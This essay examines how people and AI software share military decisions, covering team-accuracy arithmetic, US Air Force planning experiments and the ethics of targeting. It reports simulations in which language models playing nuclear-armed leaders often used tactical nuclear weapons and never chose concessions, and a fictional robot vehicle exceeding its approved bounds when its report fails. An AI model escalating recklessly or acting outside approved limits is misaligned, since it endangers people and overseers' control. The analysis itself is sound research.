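Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The team beats the machine when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

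(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *w*

Rearranged, this becomes:

*c* ÷ *w* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The officer corrects half the errors and spoils a tenth of the correct labels, so *c* ÷ *w* is 5. With software that is right 90 per cent of the time, it needs to be more than 9. She is quite discerning, since she is five times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one, and she still lowers the score. The better the machine, the more discerning she has to be:

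| Machine's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to correct an error than to spoil a right answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | More than 1.5 |
| 90% | More than 9 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

An officer's usefulness also depends on whether she and the software make the same mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 vehicles, she would misjudge 20 alone and the software would misjudge ten. If all ten are among her 20, the team can't get more than 90 right, however it chooses between their answers. If their mistakes never overlap, the team could get all 100 right by choosing the correct answer each time. An army might therefore do better with a less accurate program whose errors differ from its officers' errors.

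In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND research institute, considers software that detects roadside bombs. The easiest way for developers to raise a detector's score is to train it on badly hidden bombs, which soldiers already notice. A detector that finds far fewer bombs adds more to the team if they are all ones that soldiers would miss. Ryseff therefore wants the Pentagon to stop judging such software by how well it performs alone.

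### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which statisticians conventionally call a small effect.

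Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-machine teams did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. The true figure may be lower, because they also found signs that journals favour studies with this result. An army that compares its officers with and without new software will usually find an improvement, but it can only learn whether the officers add anything to the software by also testing the software alone.

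The combination did better on creative tasks than on decisions. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that software does well, so the two can divide it. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person picked the final answer.

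Headquarters do both types of work. Approving or rejecting a target is a decision task, while drafting a plan is closer to a creation task. On these results, an officer who develops a plan from a software draft is more likely to add something than one who approves targets from a list.

The relative skill of people and AI mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, adding it produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used software that was 73 per cent accurate on each of several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the software, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the software.

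By the formula above, people working with software that is 73 per cent accurate need to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct its errors as to spoil its right answers. The bird-watchers met this threshold, unlike the review-readers. Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement.

Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, did not significantly change how well the teams did on average. Dividing the task beforehand, so that the person and the AI each do only what they do best, might work better, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their results were too uncertain to show either a gain or a loss.

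A later medical experiment, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), fits the general pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written case histories to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a now long-outdated language model, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone, using the researchers' carefully written prompts, scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. But other doctors had already examined the patients and decided which facts belonged in the case histories. Software that a headquarters tests on a neat summary of a battle has a similar advantage, because people have already selected the facts.

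A larger obstacle to applying these averages to war is that Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that a person and an AI could each attempt alone. The analysis therefore does not cover teams such as the headquarters staff and their classifier in the missile-launcher example, where neither partner could do the whole job. It applies most directly to the single step in which an officer looks at the software's answer and accepts or rejects it.

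### The US Air Force's planning tests

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software companies and an in-house military team spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in battle. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

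| Date | Task | Without the software | With or by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide what action to take about an aircraft, ship or other object | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds |
| September 2025 | Build a full plan with support, fuel and timing | 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
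| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One job in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six jobs in that time, by one officer's account |

The April 2025 test came closest to measuring a team's performance. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software's error rate was about the same as theirs. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

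The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the series, as saying that the software's fast options in July 2025 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software might recommend a weapon with an infrared seeker without accounting for cloud, which can stop the seeker from finding its target. He thought two weeks was too little time for developers to build in checks. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

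The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives a more positive official account. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This is compatible with Claude's account if the people also produced a fair number of bad options.

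Estimates of the speed differ too. DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, as saying that the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Claude's figures work out at 120 times faster and about three times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different tools or measurements. The software was much faster by either account, but the exact multiple means little.

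Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 options, so either software ranks them or most go unread. Even with only ten options, if an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the eight-second answer takes over twenty minutes to use, longer than the human team took to produce its three options. The software saves time only if she can check an option much faster than she could have devised it, or can safely skip the check.

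In September 2025 the software seemed to produce better plans as well. Seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole plans, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling, surveillance and jamming to support it. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool took under a minute, that 97 per cent of its plans were workable, and that the organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs a language model has made up).

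The 97 per cent figure needs some care because it belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. The scenario was also unfamiliar to the officers, since Air Force training does not typically cover that kind, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison came with plenty of caveats. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The test therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed the July software's failure to allow for cloud.

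If the 97 per cent figure held in real operations, a reviewer would improve the results only if she were more than 32 times as likely to rescue a bad plan as to spoil a good one. Officers whose own plans work only half the time might struggle to do that. But checking a plan is easier than inventing one, and one lieutenant at the event described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that she and her colleagues could build on. If officers turned those drafts into better plans than they or the software could have made alone, that would be the kind of complementarity Vaccaro and colleagues found hints of in creative work. The Air Force has not published a score for the improved plans.

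The May 2026 experiment joined the three tasks into one sequence and brought in Space Force operators. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain recalls that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one job, and that the tool let them finish five or six. By then the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way, and claimed only "initial trends". Henley gives no figures for speed or quality in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a further experiment that July in which a Space Force officer led the crew.

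None of these accounts compares people alone, software alone and the two together on the same problems, so none can show that the two together decide better than either alone. They do show that software can generate plans much faster than people in a simulation. None of the accounts mentions a live opponent either. Veteran operators wrote the July 2026 scenarios and changed the rules of engagement partway through, which tests flexibility, but an enemy would also exploit the software's weaknesses, for example by moving on cloudy days once he knew that it ignored cloud. Ohlund seems aware of the gap, since he said that the series was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

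### Doing the same work with fewer people

A human-machine team can be worth having even if it decides no better than before, because it may need far fewer people. The UK Ministry of Defence expects significant staff savings in jobs that consist of handling data by clear rules, provided the force still understands the processes it has automated.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, shows imagery, other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one screen, and passes targets from one stage of approval to the next. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use the system to match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which she describes as the most efficient in American history. The corps did so with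 about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 operation.

That is a hundredfold saving, but it compares a series of exercises with a war. The corps also had two decades of improvements in communications, sensors and databases, so AI can't explain all of the saving. The comparison mainly measures how much work the cell got through, and doesn't show how often either cell chose the wrong target or how the smaller one would cope if an enemy cut its data links or fed it decoys.

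Probasco also described the corps's ambition to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Divided among 20 people, that is 50 decisions each, or one every 72 seconds if each person decides alone and does nothing else. Many rejections would take only a glance. For the doubtful cases, 72 seconds is about as long as the Patriot crew had to identify the Tornado.

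Greater speed also multiplies errors unless accuracy improves. If a cell that approves 10 strikes a day is wrong about one in twenty, it makes a mistake every other day. At 200 strikes a day and the same accuracy, it makes ten mistakes every day. A commander who wants to avoid the extra mistakes has to improve the software, give people more time for doubtful cases, or strike less often than the system allows.

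### Rare failures and deception

Defenders of human review can fairly object that average scores don't show how serious each error is. Most of an officer's corrections may be trivial, but one might save a bus full of refugees. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that even where AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth keeping people in the process if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors.

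In the earlier example, the officer corrected five errors and changed nine right answers to wrong ones. Suppose each of the nine means a missed launcher, and one of the five would have been a strike on the bus. Anyone who considers the strike on the bus worse than nine missed launchers should want her there, although the team scores 86 and the software alone scores 90. But if the strike on the bus is instead among the five errors she misses, the refugees are still killed, and the army misses nine launchers because of her changes.

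It is much less certain than the objection assumes that people will catch these errors, because bored supervisors tend to miss rare faults. Some faults are also easier to catch than others. The Ministry warns that complex automated systems collapse when they fail rather than decline gradually, and a collapse is often obvious. An officer needs hardly any training to reject a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, but she may well miss a subtler error, such as choosing the infrared missile on a cloudy day.

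The case for including a person is stronger when the enemy uses deception, which can make good software unreliable overnight. Suppose the software is right 90 times in 100 on ordinary days, but only 40 times in 100 on days when the enemy has a new decoy. The same officer still corrects half its errors and wrongly changes a tenth of its right answers. On an ordinary day she corrects five errors and spoils nine right answers, a net loss of four. On a decoy day she corrects 30 errors and spoils four right answers, a net gain of 26. Including her therefore improves the team's overall results if the enemy's decoy works on more than about two days in fifteen.

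The calculation assumes that the decoy does not fool the officer too. If she corrects only four of the 60 errors on a decoy day, she gains nothing. A person is good protection against tricks like the road-sign stickers, which fool only the classifier. But an inflatable launcher with the right shape and heat might fool anyone who sees only the software's picture. To catch it, she needs other information, such as a patrol's report or a second camera, and time to use it. An army that relies on her to detect deception but gives her only the software's evidence accepts the drawbacks of keeping her there for very little protection.

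An exercise could compare officers alone, software alone and officers with software by setting all three against the same attacks, with decoys built by an opposing team. It would have to count disasters separately from ordinary mistakes. Because disasters are rare, the organisers would need to stage far more situations that could lead to one than a real campaign would produce. But officers who had just met several decoys would expect more, so they would be more suspicious than officers whose software had been right for six months.

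## Judgement, intent and risk in command

When an exercise counts disasters separately from ordinary mistakes, someone has to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one strike on a bus full of refugees. The exercise cannot produce that number, because its scores depend on it. Choosing it is part of what military writers call judgement, which means deciding which outcomes matter and how much risk to accept for them when no rule settles the question.

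Most of the work that planners expect commanders to keep requires judgement: framing the problem, setting intent, reading the context, weighing risk, leading people and answering for the result. A writer who says that one of these tasks must stay human may mean that machines cannot do it or that people should not let them. Joel Brenner of MIT gives both reasons in Lawfare. He calls it a dangerous illusion that AI alone can beat human judgement in strategic decisions, and adds that people will not want machines alone to make the most consequential ones.

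### Why cheaper prediction could make judgement more valuable

The best-known argument that AI will make people matter more in war comes from an economist and a political scientist. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, develop a case that they had set out in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). It has six steps:

1. Recent progress in AI is progress in prediction, which they define broadly as filling in missing information from the information available. Labelling a vehicle, translating a sentence and forecasting an attack all count.
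2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so armies will do more of it.
3. A decision also needs data, a judgement about which outcomes are worth having, and an action.
4. Machines do not supply the judgement. They can pursue a goal that someone gives them, but they have no understanding of why a prediction matters.
5. When a product gets cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheap bread expands the market for butter.
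6. Cheap prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and war is short of both.

They do not claim this for every task. They expect full automation where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics and administration. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, automation is dangerous because a weapon may attack the wrong people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and an agreed goal, so people have the advantage.

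The fifth step is the weakest, and Goldfarb's own economic work shows why. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat judgement as the effort of working out what each possible outcome would be worth. In their model, prediction and judgement complement each other only while judgement is not too difficult. A commander who cannot work out what a bridge is worth gains little from knowing more exactly how likely she is to hold it. Yet Goldfarb and Lindsay's case depends on judgement in war being notoriously hard. They could reply that commanders have to decide however hard it is. A companion paper by the same three economists, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), finds that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgement and lowers that of others, so judgement as a whole need not become more valuable.

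### A river crossing or a siege

Suppose a division has to take a town on the far bank of a river. It can cross tonight under fire, or surround the town and wait six weeks for the garrison to surrender. Planning software predicts that the crossing would kill 300 of the division's soldiers and 100 civilians, and that the siege would kill 50 soldiers and 400 civilians, mostly through hunger and untreated illness.

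Let *v* be the number of soldiers' deaths that the commander treats as equal to one civilian death. The cost of each plan, counted in soldiers' deaths, is then:

crossing = 300 + 100*v*

siege = 50 + 400*v*

The crossing has the lower weighted death toll if *v*, the weight of a civilian death relative to a soldier's, is greater than about 0.83. A commander who counts all deaths equally will cross, because the weighted toll is 400 for the crossing and 450 for the siege. One who counts a civilian death as half a soldier's will choose the siege, because its toll is then 250, compared with 350 for the crossing.

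If the software then finds evidence of a large food store in the town and halves its estimate of civilian deaths in a siege, to 200, the crossing is better only if *v* is greater than 2.5. The commander who counts all deaths equally therefore changes her mind. The better prediction has changed her decision, but it does not determine what *v* should be. The calculation also omits the legal limits on such trade-offs and the possibility that a neighbouring division might need her guns during the six weeks.

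The example so far supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, but their fourth step, that machines do not supply the judgement, is doubtful if taken literally. A language model will produce a value for *v* if asked. Software could also infer the commander's value from her past decisions, which would make her judgement another thing to predict. Agrawal and colleagues claimed only that judgement was uniquely human "at the moment". But nobody has given the machine authority to set *v*. If soldiers, or the government that sent them, ask why this commander's values should decide who dies, the answer is that the government appointed her and can dismiss her. The fourth step therefore holds only as a claim that machines should not choose *v*.

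The commander on the riverbank may not have more to decide, because a defence ministry could choose one value of *v* and write it into the software for every battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify a judgement in advance, decisions tend to move to the top of an organisation. They expect war to be too varied for this in most cases, so that even junior soldiers will have to read a political situation, check a system's data and sometimes reprogram it in the field. Sparrow and Henschke predict nearly the opposite, that software will direct the people who lift and carry. Both could happen in the same army, since a corporal at a checkpoint has to judge each car afresh, while one who loads shells for fire missions that software has assigned does not.

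Better prediction may also change how much risk commanders take. Agrawal and colleagues show that it lets people choose riskier actions, which can make results vary more. For example, a commander who would not cross a river while the far bank might be mined may attempt it once software has marked a clear lane.

### Framing the problem and setting intent

Somebody had already reduced the commander's problem to a choice between a crossing and a siege. She could also have bypassed the town or offered the garrison safe passage out. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to ask for. They also warn that an opponent facing software that solves one problem well will try to change the problem. If the division's software plans excellent crossings, for example, the garrison might invite television crews into the town and offer to release the children.

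The claim that machines cannot come up with new options is weakening, since a planner can ask a language model for options that nobody has considered and will often get some. A better reason to have people frame the problem is that framing limits every later choice. A commander who sees only two options has already lost much of her authority to decide.

Setting intent means choosing the purpose of an operation and the limits on it. Software can draft the wording, but Lindsay argues in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that it cannot settle the content, for a reason that does not depend on the state of technology. He uses a standard model in which two states bargain over something such as territory, and either can go to war instead. The outcome depends on each side's power, the costs of war, what each side demands, and how uncertain they are about all of these. AI can affect every one of these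 factors. But a state cannot get the most power, the lowest cost, the most influence and the least uncertainty all at once, and the model does not determine which it should prefer. Lindsay therefore treats what is worth killing and dying for as a judgement that AI "cannot make". His argument shows that calculation alone does not produce a preference, which would also be true if a person did the calculating. It does not settle whose preferences should count, which is a matter of authority.

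### Machines that receive intent

Some researchers who want people to keep setting intent also want machines to receive it, as subordinates do under mission command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) offer this as a replacement for meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people should understand a system well enough, and have the time and means, to direct its use of force. They object that such control assumes a person can keep watching and step in. Jamming can cut the radio link this requires, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. Under "meaningful human command", the commander states a purpose, priorities and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the purpose and may pass parts of the task to other machines. Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for a set of bounded actions that a system may take in situations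 its commanders have foreseen, which is closer to a patient's advance instructions to doctors.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles keep the rescue helicopters away, so the commander entrusts him to a robotic vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If it estimates that a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must report this with a recommendation. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's radio message does not get through, and it goes ahead. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

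They use the story to revise an assessment that Robert Bunker wrote for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, which asked whether the principles of mission command could apply to machines:

| Principle | What it requires | Bunker's answer, 2020 | Revised answer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | The same picture of the problem | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
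| Commander's intent | Acting on purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Being told what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting without orders, within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Taking risks that serve the mission | Yes | Yes |

Four answers improved between 2020 and 2026, partly because of advances in AI that Hepworth and colleagues reviewed. Their main demonstration is a story, and they decided that the vehicle in it would interpret its orders correctly. They also concede that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that nobody has yet defined a machine's understanding. The "yes" for shared understanding is therefore closer to a design goal than a finding.

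A harder test of the idea is a case where the commander knows that friendly guns will shell the detour at four o'clock but has not thought to mention it. A human driver who had been at the morning briefing might remember, stop and try the radio again. The vehicle could also account for the shelling, but only if someone had foreseen the need and given it the briefing. Short statements of intent work between officers because both already know much of what the statements leave out.

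### Estimating, accepting and bearing risk

Risk acceptance is the only principle in the table with an unqualified yes in both years. This conflicts less than it seems to with the UK Ministry of Defence's position that risk "will remain a human responsibility", because "risk" covers several tasks.

Hepworth and colleagues think machines suit risk acceptance because they can quantify a risk and act on the result, but that mostly describes estimating risk. In their story, the commander chose the route and set the 5 per cent limit, so a person accepted the risk until the radio failed. The vehicle then exposed a wounded man to a danger nobody had approved. Since a machine can do this, the Ministry's sentence makes sense only as a rule. To follow it, the commander would have had to say beforehand what the vehicle should do if it reached the limit and could not report.

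A machine bears no risk because it has nothing to lose, and Lindsay points out that this affects how opponents read a threat. A state that sends robots may be using its most effective weapon, or it may be unwilling to lose anybody, and its opponent cannot tell which. An opponent who suspects the state is unwilling to lose anybody may look for ways to hurt people instead of fighting machines. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more attacks on civilians. In contrast, survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible when it leaves people less power to hold them back. Both findings could be right, because sending a robot to fight spares a government losses, while automating a launch removes its chance to back down.

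### Language models in simulated crises

To observe how language models handle such risks, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them but not the scores Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

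Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the program escalated its less extreme choices. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games, but that figure does not measure the use of weapons. The opponent stepped back after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them.

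GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline it was usually restrained, and it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, and its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point scale rose from 175 to 900. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not predict the change. An army that tested such a model only in exercises without a deadline would overestimate its caution.

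The design limits what else the games can show. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story, and four games are very few. Some of the behaviour also came from the instructions. He calls Gemini "the madman" for cultivating an unpredictable image, but the brief described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Claude produced similar reasoning when it played that leader. One scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, yet Payne counts reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as support for a theory of how rising powers behave. No people played, so the games cannot show whether human leaders would have been more careful in the same position.

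An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), did include people. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive, but the study also found considerable agreement between the experts and the models at a general level. They differed mainly in particular actions, and the differences varied with the model and its instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. In the same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated to some degree when running simulated nations, in ways that were hard to predict. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. The results are weak evidence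 of how newer models would behave, but they are a reason to test those models in the same way.

### Reading context when AI is no longer narrow

The British concept note's forecast that people would handle context and novelty better than machines applied only to narrow AI. Whether it still applies depends on which of the note's two definitions of general intelligence is used. The preface defines general intelligence as doing everything a human brain can do, equally well, while a footnote defines it as applying intelligence to any problem without modification. The models in Payne's games were general-purpose products not built for nuclear crises, so they are much closer to the footnote's definition than to the preface's. The note has no category for machines that meet one definition but not the other. British planners have since returned to the subject, for example in Walker and Smeddle (2024),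 *Decision-making*, a paper on how teams of people and machines decide.

The claim about context has held up least well. Payne's models worked out from plain descriptions which actions were more serious, and all three treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a different kind of step. They also described each other as opportunistic, erratic or prone to bluffing, and these descriptions largely matched how the models behaved. A machine that can do this can interpret at least some context, although it is working from a written summary from which somebody has already removed the irrelevant parts.

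The claim about novelty has better support. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that automated systems do badly outside the conditions their designers planned for. In Payne's games, the models' forecasts were fairly accurate until a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. Gemini's written reasoning once included the possibility that an opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast another threat, and the opponent struck. People make this mistake too, and Payne compares it with the miscalculations before the First World War. Because his games had no human players, they show that recent models still have this weakness but not that it is worse in machines than in people.

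There is less evidence on deception. The Ministry reproduces a picture that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after changes too small for the eye to notice. The Ministry did not expect machines to begin questioning their own assessments until after the era of narrow AI. Payne's models did produce such criticism, but it had little effect. In one game Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risk of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. None of this evidence shows whether a newer model would detect a doctored image.

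### Leading people and answering for the result

Goldfarb and Lindsay say flatly that AI cannot replace leadership. A leader gives subordinates a shared purpose, so that they use their initiative well when nobody is there to instruct them. Software can write a stirring speech, and researchers can study whether soldiers would follow it. Hepworth and colleagues report a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow, in which American cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. The study measured what cadets said they would do, and a generation that had grown up with such systems might answer differently. Even if they did, one obstacle to machine leadership would remain, because no improvement in software would let a machine share the soldiers' danger as an officer can. When she orders a river crossing and goes over in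 the second boat, her soldiers know she could be killed.

Accountability for the result does not depend on skill. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, divides command into what a commander *does* (make decisions and lead) and what a commander *has* (responsibility, authority and accountability). Machines can take over parts of the first group as they improve. The second group comes from an institution that appoints the commander and can call her to account, so a machine would not acquire it by planning better. Whether a machine could fairly be blamed is a question for moral philosophy, but an army that blamed one would mainly be excusing the people who sent it.

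### Whether shared reasoning changes who decides

People could keep all of that authority while machines still shaped their choices. Peter Layton, an Australian researcher, argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025) that a human-machine team is a new kind of actor, because its decisions combine human and machine reasoning. Decision-support software works with quantities, so he expects it to favour attrition, which means destroying men and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them, because attrition is easy to count. It would be less suited to manoeuvre, which aims to surprise and panic enemy commanders until they stop resisting and is harder to quantify. He concludes that headquarters using such software will drift towards static, grinding war without anyone choosing it.

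The river crossing shows how this could happen. The software predicts 300 deaths among the soldiers for the crossing and 50 for the siege. It may have no figure for the chance that a night assault would frighten the garrison into surrendering by morning. The commander would then see the expected deaths from the bolder option but not its main benefit.

Layton's evidence from real wars is weak, as he partly admits. He calls it "conceivable, but unprovable" that Ukraine's Delta system contributed to the static fighting of 2023, and deep minefields and a shortage of shells explain much of that stalemate. In Gaza, he says, Israel's Lavender software found foot soldiers more easily than senior commanders, and foot soldiers came to dominate the target lists. That fits his argument, but a government that wanted to kill as many fighters as possible would have produced the same lists. Payne's games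 also cast doubt on Layton's claim that machines cannot reason about an enemy's will. The models in those games wrote at length about their opponents' resolve and sometimes surprised them.

His practical advice does not depend on that claim. He wants designers to choose deliberately, for each kind of decision, how much weight to give the machine's part of the reasoning. Staff officers have always shaped what their generals see, but those officers differ from one headquarters to the next. If a whole army uses the same program, it may push every headquarters toward similar judgements, and commanders who compare notes will notice nothing unusual.

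### Chinese views

Chinese military writers often begin with doubts about their own officers. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, describes the "five incapables", a slogan used in the Chinese military press for the view that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Western writers expect people to remain in command because of similar abilities. An army that thinks its officers lack them has more reason to rely on machines, which may help explain the interest in decision aids for senior commanders that Kaushal and colleagues found in China.

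Elsa Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity* that the AlphaGo program's defeat of leading Go players strongly impressed Chinese strategists, who saw it as a sign of what AI could do in command. Some foresaw a point when people could no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions in battle. Others expected the best results from combining human and machine intelligence, much as Western planners do. More recently, Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems they could not trust.

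In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not depend on how well a machine would make that decision. It did not cover software that advises the person deciding, or how either country could check what the other had built.

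## The ethical contribution: responsibility, restraint and refusal

The agreement between Biden and Xi keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Many planners want the same for much smaller decisions, such as whether to fire on a particular house, because they see these as ethical decisions. But they use "ethical" for at least four different contributions, and a machine might supply some of them without the others.

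Paul Scharre tells a story in *Army of None* that helps to separate them. He was once with a US Army sniper team on a mountain in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around their position with a few goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, who arrived soon afterwards. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, although Scharre writes that the law of war would have allowed it, because she was taking part in the fighting and the law sets no minimum age for a target.

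Recognising that the shot was legal but wrong takes both *applying the law of war* and *moral judgement*. The team used the power of *refusal or mercy* when they held their fire at some risk to themselves, and could also have used it to disobey an order to shoot. Somebody would have had to *accept responsibility* for the child's death if they had shot her, or for any soldier who died because they let her go.

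Software may become very good at the legal part. A language model can also write a competent paragraph on why shooting the girl would be wrong, so it is no longer safe to say that machines cannot produce moral judgements, whether or not they understand them. It is harder to say whether a machine can refuse. Designers can build a weapon that will not fire near a hospital, but whoever holds the password can remove the restriction. Nobody had that kind of control over Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968 and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. On responsibility, the UK Ministry of Defence holds that no machine will have ethical or legal autonomy as long as AI remains narrow.

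### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Much of the law a targeting officer applies comes from three rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts versions of all three rules as binding custom.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker in doubt about a person's status must treat them as a civilian. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, choose the weapon and timing that will harm civilians least, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation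 to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

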